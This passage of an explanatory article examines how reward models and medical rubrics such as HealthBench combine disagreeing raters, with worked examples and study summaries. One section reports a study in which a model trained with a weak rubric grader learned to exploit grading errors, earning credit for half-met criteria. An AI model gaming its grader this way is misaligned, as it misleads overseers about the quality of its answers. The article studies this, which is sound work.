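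Centring also assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything. Of the three American psychiatrists, the one with the lowest average rating gave the highest scores for harm. Subtracting a single number from all of that rater's scores can't correct both the low average and the high harm scores.

Centring also cannot reconcile opposite rankings. Suppose a restrictive doctor scores N, D and P at 9, 7 and 2, and a prescribing doctor scores them at 1, 3 and 8. Their averages are 6 and 4, so the prescribing doctor is stricter by two points. Subtracting each doctor's average gives +3, +1 and −4 for the restrictive doctor and −3, −1 and +4 for the prescribing doctor. This removes the difference in strictness but not the difference in norms, and all three answers average zero across the two doctors.

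Some developers also divide each rater's centred scores by their spread, so that a doctor who uses the whole scale doesn't outweigh one who stays between 4 and 6. This is fair if the first doctor just likes extreme numbers, but if she feels more strongly, it removes information about the strength of her preferences, which is the reason to collect scores.

### Majority votes and the Copeland rule

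A developer who has several raters' judgements of each pair of answers can reduce them to one label before training by keeping the majority preference. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers do this deliberately and treat disagreement between raters as noise.

Using only the majority result for each pair of answers changes the voting rule. The theorem about Borda scores still holds, but the share of raters who prefer y to z is replaced by 1 if y won the vote and 0 if it lost. An answer's Borda score is then the share of the other candidates that it beats by majority. Ranking answers by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the cough pool, N beats both D and P, and D beats P, so N comes first however common each answer is among the candidates.

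*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks an answer first if it beats every other answer by majority. No answer does so when majorities form a cycle. In a cycle of three answers, each wins one contest, so they tie.

Majority labels also erase the margin, because a 55% majority and a unanimous pool produce the same label. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that when every label for a pair is the same, no finite gap between the two scores fits best. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large scores or the end of the training run. The size of the gap then depends on the developer's settings, not on the size of the doctors' majority. If training stopped when the model gave N a 95% chance of beating P, the gap would be 2.94. Even at a tilt strength of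 1, a chatbot that started out undecided between them would then give N rather than P 95% of the time, although 45% of the doctors prefer P.

An and colleagues propose a training loss that follows majorities without a separate vote:

$$\text{loss}=-\,y\,\tanh\!\Big[k\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores, and y is +1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 if not. The developer sets k, τ and λ. The first term flattens out once the gap is large, so D gains little more from beating P by a very large margin than by a clear one. The second term keeps the scores finite. The paper proves that for any single pair, the best-fitting gap favors the answer most raters chose. In the cough pool, a small enough λ puts N first. The paper's experiments use artificial preferences, so it is not yet known how the loss behaves with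 real raters.

### How many doctors does a majority need?

A majority vote on a pair can find the pool's majority only if enough people vote, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons had one rater. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that standard training respects majorities when each comparison has a single rater. The majority in that result is the one recorded label, not the pool's majority. In the cough pool, a doctor drawn at random prefers D to N 45% of the time, so a single label can easily differ from the pool's majority.

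Making the panels larger helps, but only slowly. Suppose the three kinds of advice appear in thousands of differently worded pairs, a new panel votes on each pair, and the reward model gives every wording of the same advice the same score. When N is compared with D, the majority will favor N in some pairs and D in others, because some panels happen to contain more doctors from the delaying country.

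| Doctors per pair | Panels that prefer N to D | Average win rate of N | Average win rate of D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 72.5% | D |
| 3 | 57% | 57% | 71% | D |
| 19 | 67% | 67% | 66% | N |
| 101 | 84% | 84% | 58% | N |
| Whole pool | 100% | 100% | 50% | N |

N overtakes D only when panels prefer it more than two-thirds of the time. With a 55–45 split, that takes 19 doctors per pair, though a more lopsided split needs fewer. With three doctors, a common panel size, the developer would believe it was training on majority opinion but would still get the compromise answer. Most HealthBench cases had only two physicians, who can't form a majority when they disagree.

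### Estimating who is reliable

The Dawid–Skene model gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, whereas a majority vote counts everyone equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the model for compiling patient records when nobody knows the true answer to a question about the patient.

In the model, each item i has an unknown true answer k, and π_k is how common that answer is. Each rater j has a table of probabilities θ, which gives the chance that she gives each answer when the truth is k. The documentation of Stan, a program for statistical modelling, writes the probability of all the observed answers as

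$$p(y)=\prod_{i}\sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta_{j,k}(y_{ij})$$

The usual fitting algorithm starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct. It then counts how often each rater agrees with these provisional answers, recalculates the probable answers with more weight on the raters who agreed most, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

The last product in the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. That is reasonable for slips, but doctors who follow the same norm all depart from another country's norm on the same items and in the same direction.

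Consider 60 raters who follow one norm and 40 who follow another. They answer yes-or-no questions, never slip, and disagree on 30% of the items. A simplified version of the method gives each rater a single accuracy. On the contested items the vote is 60 to 40, so the method takes the larger group's answers as the truth. The smaller group agrees with that truth on the other 70% of items, so its estimated accuracy is 70%. The larger group looks perfect, but a perfect rater would have infinite weight, so suppose the developer caps accuracy at 99%. A rater with accuracy a has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), and the smaller group's share of the total weight is

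$$\frac{40\ln(0.70/0.30)}{40\ln(0.70/0.30)+60\ln(0.99/0.01)}=\frac{33.9}{33.9+275.7}\approx 0.11$$

The smaller group's influence on contested items has fallen from 40% to 11%. If the two answers seemed equally likely at the outset, the method would also turn a 60 to 40 split into odds of more than 10^100 to 1 in favour of the larger group's answer.

The method can adopt the smaller group's norm if the larger group is less consistent. Suppose members of the larger group depart from their group's usual answer on a quarter of all items, while members of the smaller group never do. On a typical contested item, 45 raters give the larger group's usual answer and 55 give the other one. The method then treats the smaller group's norm as the truth and rates the larger group 60% accurate. In this example, that happens whenever members of the larger group depart from their usual answer more than one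 time in six. The method selects the answer with the most consistent support, which may or may not be good medical practice.

The same estimates can be useful if the developer reads them before acting on them. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents software for the model, partly to show what kinds of error each expert makes. Its examples include anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth. If the tables for 40 raters all show the same error, such as calling for an antibiotic when the "truth" is that none is needed, a shared norm explains this better than carelessness does.

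### Test questions and agreement thresholds

Developers also screen raters by checking their responses to test questions against an answer key. This works well for catching people who click at random, but if the key follows one country's guidelines, it also excludes raters who follow another country's standards.

Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 60 from a larger group and 40 from a smaller one. Each rater answers 20 test questions drawn at random from the same material and needs 16 correct answers to pass. The answer key follows the larger group's norm, so everyone in that group passes, while a member of the smaller group has a 70% chance of matching the key on each question and about a 24% chance of passing. On average, between nine and ten of the 40 would remain, and the smaller group's share of the pool would drop from 40% to 14%. Drawing the test questions only from items on which both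 norms agree would let all 100 pass and still catch raters who click at random, but the developer would have to know in advance where the norms differ.

An agreement threshold removes items rather than raters. With a large panel, requiring at least 80% agreement discards every item that splits raters 60–40. If only two raters judge each item and the developer keeps the items on which they agree, such a contested item has a 52% chance of being kept, because the two raters often come from the same group. Of the contested items that are kept, 69% carry the larger group's answer, and requiring three raters to agree raises this to 77%. The filter is meant to remove disputes, but it also removes a good part of the evidence for the smaller group's side.

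*RubricsTree* (2026) applies an agreement threshold to a training reward. It trains a language model on the part of HealthBench that keeps only criteria on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as when to refer an emergency, and describes these criteria as a reliable, low-variance training signal. They probably are, and a chatbot that learned them would be safer in any country. But on disputed matters, the model's answers still depend on what it learned earlier. If no criterion concerns antibiotics for a cough, N, D and P can all earn full marks, and the doctors' judgments don't affect which one the patient gets.

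### How a rubric combines several doctors

When doctors write a rubric together, or a developer merges their criteria, their views combine in another way. The reward is a sum of points, so each doctor's influence depends on how many points they attach to a criterion.

Suppose two doctors each give +4 to the criterion "recommends an antibiotic now" and a third gives it −10. Under the reward formula for rubrics, an answer that recommends the antibiotic scores 8/18, or 0.44, and one that doesn't scores 10/18, or 0.56. The reward therefore favors not recommending the antibiotic, although a majority vote would have favored recommending it. This may be right if the third doctor knows of a serious danger, but she may also just use large numbers more freely than her colleagues, which is another form of the strictness problem.

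*JHealthBench-L*, the version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for use in Japan, found conflicts of this kind in the original rubrics. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks how to time her dose of sertraline, an antidepressant, to feel less groggy. The rubric gave an answer 7 points for suggesting that she could split the dose or skip one, but deducted 10 if it recommended such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist, and 8 if it said that a change in timing always requires seeing a professional first. The Japanese team traces the contradiction to the merging of several physicians' criteria. Its reviewers changed the +7 to −10 because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse.

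The same rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine to counter drowsiness and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. The reviewers compromised by specifying an amount that has little effect on breast milk, about 200–300 mg a day. Some apparent differences in norms come only from vague criteria, and more precise wording can satisfy both sides. More precise wording could not settle the dispute over skipping doses, so someone had to choose between the two positions.

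### Moving a rubric to another country

HealthBench contains conversations from many countries, and its physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. A rubric can therefore include several national standards, as long as each standard is applied only to the conversation it was written for. This condition no longer holds once a conversation is translated.

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and had a language model judge how well the conversations and their rubrics fit Japanese medicine. The model classed 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the rubric criteria. The 39% figure is probably too low. Each conversation has about a dozen criteria, yet the counts for criteria add up to only 5,000, so the model seems to have judged each rubric as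 a whole. One unsuitable criterion may have been enough to mark the whole rubric for adjustment.

*JHealthBench-L*, from November 2026, examines individual criteria and puts physicians in charge. The team chose 79 consultations with patients or other lay people. A language model drafted Japanese versions and cited its sources. A specialist then accepted or rewrote each item, two other physicians reviewed the result, and a final review settled their objections. About a third of the criteria in the finished rubrics (335 of 1,022) had clearly changed to fit Japanese practice, but the team had deliberately weighted the sample towards cases likely to need changes.

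To measure the effect, the team graded answers from 18 language models with the adapted rubrics and with a plain translation. The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.817, so about 139 of the 153 pairs of models kept their order. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Verdicts on single criteria were much less stable. In 44 of the cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so the team could grade identical answers twice. The verdict flipped 17.7% of the time when the criterion's wording had changed and 7.3% of the time when it had not, so roughly ten of the 17.7 percentage points come from the changes themselves. For criteria that the drafting model had rebuilt around Japanese practice, the verdict flipped 25.5% of the time.

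In one example, about acute chest pain, the original conversation is in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. After translation, none of 54 answers to the Japanese user met this criterion. When the physicians replaced the numbers with 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance, 48 of the 54 met it. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119 and not to drive, and scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. It also lost points under the translated rubric for not mentioning that the patient could take an aspirin.

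Replacing product names isn't always enough to adapt a rubric for another country. In a pilot case about cough syrup, the original Italian rubric penalised a wrong statement about a product's ingredients. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so with only the name changed, the criterion would have penalised a correct statement. It had to be rewritten to keep its purpose.

The team explains the stable averages by changes that partly cancel out when the points for a case are added up. The adaptation raised the scores of the five commercial models by 0.045 to 0.078, while the other 13 changed by between −0.021 and +0.040. But the commercial models were already among the top eight with the translated rubrics, so their gains changed the order little. A translated rubric is therefore good enough for ranking models roughly, but not for judging whether an answer suits a Japanese patient.

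Other teams base their benchmarks on their own country's medicine. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 criteria. The 141 physicians who built it drew on local practice as well as guidelines, and some of the criteria concern Chinese regulations. All the criteria count equally, which avoids arguments over weights but means that missing a drug interaction lowers the score no more than omitting a courtesy. *JHealthBench-L* describes several more benchmarks, including HealthBench-BR, which tests knowledge of Brazil's official guidelines, and KampoBench, a set of rubrics for traditional Japanese medicine, which shows that a country can have more than one medical standard.

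### Rubrics as training rewards

A mistaken criterion gives a model the wrong score in a test, but in training it can also change what the model says. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses GRPO, which samples 16 answers to the same prompt, scores them and shifts the language model towards those that beat the group's average. A criterion that all 16 answers fail has no effect. But if one answer included a Brazilian emergency number, the translated chest-pain rubric would give it 9 points more than the others, and training would make such answers more common. An error that barely affects a ranking of finished models can therefore have a large effect on a model in training. This is an inference, because the Japanese team tested models but did not train any.

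The group comparison makes training less sensitive to a strict grader. If the language model doing the grading takes the same amount off every answer to a prompt, the group's average falls by that amount too.

Several projects now train directly on HealthBench's criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations and keeps the rest for testing, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses everything outside the benchmark's hardest subset. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different kinds of reward and compared the results on 1,000 others:

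| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A language model's overall rating of the answer | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly help, and the physicians' own criteria did about as well as those derived from a reference answer. But the test also uses HealthBench criteria, so a high score shows that the model has learned HealthBench's standard, including any mistakes and regional assumptions that the training and test rubrics share. For example, the Japanese reviewers found a criterion that would teach a model to leave out good advice. It took 8 points off an answer for telling the user what to do until the ambulance arrived, evidently because someone had entered the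 wrong sign.

In the rubric-based runs in this table, the grading model read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. In the project's main experiments, this worked better than adding up fixed weights. But when two criteria conflict, as they did over the sertraline, the grading model's rating determines which doctor's criterion takes priority, and there is no explicit weight to show how the conflict was resolved.

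The grader can also misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion, and the model learns to exploit those errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both graders' decisions against those of three leading models. Early in medical training with the weak grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. The weak grader had often given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied what was required. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

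Even with a better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared answers without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including a piece of information, and few penalised padding or false claims. *ClinConsensus* suggests that rubrics can also differ greatly from ordinary practice. When Chinese physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of its cases, other physicians found that they met only 34% of the criteria. A model that learned to satisfy most of the 30 criteria would give advice unlike that of the doctors whose profession the rubric represents.

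Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting unclear criteria improves agreement. They found the criteria on which five AI graders disagreed most, had one of the graders, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly, and measured agreement again. On a set of news summaries, the graders agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On HealthBench, their agreement with one another did not detectably change, and their agreement with physicians fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Clarifying a criterion settles what graders should look for, so if physicians disagreed about it because they follow different norms, rewriting it means choosing one of those norms. In this procedure, a language model made that choice without consulting any physician's judgement.

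## What have experiments with mixed groups of raters found?

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets neither condition, so researchers need experiments to find out whose standard a reward model learns. Some researchers simulate the raters, which lets them set each group's size and preferences. Others use real people, whose disagreements are more realistic but harder to trace to a group.

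### When one group outnumbers another

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) varied the group sizes directly. They used GPT-4 in place of human raters, with written instructions that gave two groups of users different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons and used it to train the language model Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's ranking of a pair of answers, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained Tulu2-7B to the original.

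| Majority to minority | Reward model accuracy: majority | Reward model accuracy: minority | Chatbot win rate: majority | Chatbot win rate: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |

Accuracy for the minority fell by 21 percentage points once the majority was twice the minority's size, and by only 7 more as the majority grew further. Theory predicts this abrupt drop, because accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher. When the groups disagree about a pair of answers, the larger group's preferred answer scores higher whether that group makes up 67% of the pool or 91%.

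These results support the majority outcome over the compromise. In the earlier cough pool, the reward model ranked the answers D, N, P. That order matches each country's ranking on two of the three pairs, so its accuracy would have been 67% for both.

The imbalance may also have reduced accuracy on pairs where the groups agreed. The reward model's average accuracy across the two groups fell from 69% to 57%. If the team tested both groups on the same pairs, contested pairs can't explain the fall, because the model is right for exactly one group however it ranks a contested pair.

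A smaller experiment used fixed rules instead of raters. The majority, 80% of the pool, preferred positive film reviews of any length, and the other 20% preferred short reviews of any sentiment, so short, positive reviews would have suited everyone. With a single reward model, the language model GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, which shows that a minority's preference can go unmet even when nobody opposes it.

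Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found a similar pattern in two existing datasets they had adapted to make some preferences rare. In one, they assigned each user one of five types of preference. Two types were common, with 60% and 25% of users, and three were rare, with 5% each. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model correctly predicted the choices of users with common preferences 79% of the time. For users with rare preferences it was right only 31% of the time, so reversing its rankings would have predicted their choices better. In the other dataset, where the minority was the 15% of users with the least widely shared preferences, the model was right 88% of the time for the majority and 57% for the minority.

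### Why one reward model can't suit every group

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove an "impossibility result" for a single reward model. The main idea is easiest to see with two groups. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of each group that prefer the first answer in a pair, and let η be the first group's share of the pool. The pooled share is p = ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₂, so its distance from the first group's own view is

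$$|p-p_1|=(1-\eta)\,|p_2-p_1|$$

In the cough pool, 55% prefer N to D, which is 45 points from the restrictive country's share and 55 points from the delaying country's. The theorem shows that pooling also affects the chatbot. Under certain assumptions, a chatbot trained on the pooled reward must do worse by a group's own standard than one trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the pool shrinks.

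The result is less surprising than its name suggests, because one chatbot can't fully satisfy people who want different things. The formula gives a shortfall for the majority too. The evidence that the majority's standard wins comes from the experiment with different ratios, not from the theorem.

### Training for the worst-off group

The remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF* first groups raters by their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In the simulation, it sorted all the users correctly after four rounds.

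The chatbot's training then follows a max-min rule. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's answers the lowest average score, and trains the chatbot to raise that score. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

Suppose each doctor in the cough pool values her first choice at 1, her second at ½ and her last at 0. Always giving D would be worth ½ to the restrictive country and 1 to the delaying country. A max-min chatbot that wasn't held close to the starting model would instead give N a third of the time and D two-thirds of the time, which is worth ⅔ to each country. It would do the same if the countries split 90–10, because the rule doesn't depend on group size. This protects a minority, but it also gives a norm held by one doctor in a hundred as much influence as the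 norm held by the other 99, whether or not the evidence supports it.

The rule also requires scores that are comparable between groups, but Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 1 to all the delaying country's scores would make the restrictive country look worse off until the chatbot always gave N. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, and that choice can determine which country's standard the chatbot follows.

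In the experiment from the table, the max-min chatbot won 58% of comparisons when judged by the first group's preferences and 60% when judged by the second's. It seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row (56% and 52%). In two other pairs of groups, the second group gained only 2 or 3 points over ordinary training on equal groups. Each test used 50 prompts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results don't show how well the method works when one group is much larger.

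Later researchers have tried to help minorities without making the majority worse off. Zhao and colleagues started with a model that received information about each user. On the dataset with five types of preference, it was right 70% of the time for the minority and 78% for the majority. Further training on minority data alone raised accuracy for the minority to 83% but cut it to 49% for the majority. Their own method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one final model to reproduce the specialists' score gaps. It reached 74% for the minority and 79% for the majority.

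This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the final model receives a user identifier and examples of the user's past choices, so it can give the same answer different scores for different people. That information isn't always enough. Two other personalised methods were right only 31% and 34% of the time for the minority on the same dataset, no better or barely better than the standard reward model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most examples reflect common preferences.

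*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that methods based on groups usually need stable, coherent groups, while real preferences may be more fluid. A doctor's country is easy to record and rarely changes, so groups based on country are stable. They are less coherent, because clinicians in one country often differ a great deal.

### Do the scores show when real raters are divided?

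In the experiments described so far, researchers constructed the groups. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes the judgments of real raters in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Xu and colleagues cited this analysis as evidence that most disagreement is more than error. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. They found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with the most disagreement.

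The researchers read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The answers interpret the prompt differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
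| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some raters missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

None of the categories is a professional norm. The prompts came mostly from ordinary chatbot users, and raters disagreed most often about how long an answer should be. Doctors who disagree about antibiotics differ over what the answer should recommend, so these datasets provide only indirect evidence about disagreements like theirs.

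The team then trained reward models on each dataset, some on the majority's choice for each pair of answers and others on every rater's choice. They tested the models on new pairs and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher. If four raters split two to two, the best-fitting prediction is 50% for each answer.

| How raters judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
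|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when raters disagreed as when they agreed. With majority labels, their average predictions correspond to score gaps of roughly 1.4 for divided pairs and 1.3 for agreed ones. With all labels, both gaps are about 0.7. Reward models trained directly on HelpSteer2's majority scores had the same problem, with average gaps of 0.83 points for strongly divided pairs and 0.81 for agreed ones.

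A developer therefore can't find the pairs that divide raters by looking for small gaps. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at identifying these pairs. Models that predict a range of scores did better.

One likely reason for the large gaps is that a reward model has to judge new pairs by features such as length. If longer answers usually won in training, the model will strongly favour the longer of two very different answers, and these may be the pairs on which raters disagree because their tastes differ.

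These models clearly favoured one answer, as in the majority outcome, rather than treating the two as nearly equal. But the test measures confidence in whichever answer the model favoured, so it doesn't show that most raters chose that answer. The researchers also didn't group the raters by background, so nobody knows which groups preferred the other answer.

As expected, training on majority labels increased the models' confidence on every kind of pair. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that a hate-speech classifier was similarly overconfident on posts whose three raters had disagreed, and suggests that reward models might have the same problem. But with only three raters per post, a two-to-one split may just mean that one rater misread the post.

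Replacing the reward model with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where human raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. It also consistently favoured certain kinds of response where people were split. When two refusals differed in whether they encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge preferred the one that did 77% of the time and the other 12% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would adopt that preference without consulting any clinicians.

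### Keeping every rating

If majority labels lose information, keeping all the ratings might produce a better model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

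The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
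| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 ≈ 1.53). More training data could explain part of the advantage. Unanimous ratings were rare, so the version trained only on those had very little data. But averaging still did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer.

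The way the researchers broke ties may explain this. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, and when that happened, the researchers picked one at random as the "majority". Many of the majority labels may therefore have been one person's opinion, which would explain why they worked little better than using one rater throughout. An average keeps some information from all three ratings. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting in very small panels, but weak evidence about a vote among a hundred doctors.

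Ali and colleagues trained separate models on women's and men's ratings. Women had rated the answers as more toxic than men had, and the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers. A developer who cared only about lowering toxicity could therefore discard the men's ratings, but this would make the model less representative of the pool of raters.

The same pattern appeared with emotional awareness. Liberal participants gave lower ratings than conservatives, and White participants gave lower ratings than Black participants. In both cases, the models trained on the harsher group's ratings scored higher. These comparisons show that a model's behaviour depends on who rated its training data. But the measure of success seems to favour strict raters, and it comes from GPT-4o-mini, which applies its own standard. Two experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of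 50 answers. To measure representation, the researchers would have had to ask the original groups whether the new answers reflected their views.

The same problem would arise in medicine. If a chatbot trained on every doctor's ratings recommended fewer antibiotics, patients might benefit, but this wouldn't show that it had taken account of doctors from the country that prescribes more, because it might have learned only from the doctors who disagreed with them.

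This experiment used real raters, but it didn't compare the pooled models with each group's preferences, so it can't show whether pooling produces an average or the majority's standard. After adjusting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity, it found no significant difference between Germans and Americans on any of the five qualities. Like the studies of lay raters, that analysis mainly detects differences in strictness.

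### What a single winner discards

A label that names the best answer doesn't record whether the others were acceptable, so that information is lost before training begins. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Malaysia. The country's year of independence can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If the label names only one date, a reward model can't learn that the other is also reasonable.

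The researchers recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and got usable data from 20. They used 107 prompts, mostly about contentious local matters such as language, religion and work. Three participants judged three AI answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Choosing only one answer as the best would discard at least one of those answers.

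All three participants accepted a practical answer about the use of Malay in a private company. Two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A label that records only one winning answer would drop those two acceptances. Across the whole study, such labels would discard 80% of the acceptances for answers in the third position.

The 79% is about what random acceptance would produce, given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of the three participants would accept a given answer with probability 0.65² × (3 − 2 × 0.65), or about 0.72. By the same formula, at least two of the three answers would have majority acceptance in about 80% of cases. The main result therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the discarded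 answers represent the views of particular communities. The participants' written reasons suggest that some of those answers do, but the study is too small to compare ethnic groups.

The counts of winners are also unreliable, because 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner. Answers in the first position won 57 times and those in the second won 36 times, although the second had slightly more acceptances overall. The rule for breaking ties could be the only reason the first position won more often.

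Chua and colleagues trained no reward model, so their study doesn't show which standard one would learn, but it does show the value of asking raters which answers they find acceptable. If the doctors in the cough pool accepted their first two choices, D would be acceptable to all of them, N to 55% and P to 45%. A developer could then see that D was a compromise and that N was still acceptable to most of the pool, which comparisons alone can't show.

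### Raters from several countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compared a general-purpose reward model's choices with those of members of the public in seven countries, drawn from the PRISM dataset, before fine-tuning a separate version for each country. The model's agreement with the raters ranged from 52% in Mexico and 55% in Chile to 63% in Israel and 64% in South Africa, where guessing would give 50%.

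Such gaps could mean that the reward model had learned a standard closer to some countries' than to others'. However, PRISM's raters judged their own conversations, so the pairs from some countries may have been harder to predict. The researchers also left out the United States and Britain, which they took to represent majority opinion, so their figures can't show whether the model suits those two countries better.

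The subject most needs an experiment that trains a reward model on ratings from clinicians in several countries, then tests it separately on each country's clinicians. A search of research preprints found none, though one may exist in a medical journal or inside a company. OpenAI has feedback from physicians in 60 countries and could run such a test if it records each physician's country.

The closest medical projects used groups of raters too narrow to reveal differences between countries. *ChiMed-GPT* (2023) trained a Chinese medical reward model on about 4,000 questions, each with one answer from a doctor and one from another language model. The doctor's answer was always preferred, so the data couldn't record disagreement between doctors. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used the preferences of three internal medicine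 physicians to train a model that writes clinical notes. With only three raters, one physician's habits could account for a third of the standard the model learned.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) comes closer to the problem of conflicting norms. It proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's recommendation, and estimating a clinician's competence separately from her preferences. It also treats the clinic's payment contract as part of the context. A clinician paid for each service might refer a patient to a cardiologist, while one whose contract rewards good outcomes at lower cost might override a recommendation to refer the same patient. If a developer pooled their decisions without recording the contracts, the reward model's training data would contain two opposing norms from a single country.

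## Can a reward model keep a range of scores instead of one?

On the MultiPref data, ordinary reward models were about as confident when raters disagreed as when they agreed, partly because a single score can't record disagreement. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of hidden context, gives each answer a spread of scores to represent how different raters would value it. The spread doesn't come from a lack of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

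### A mean and a spread

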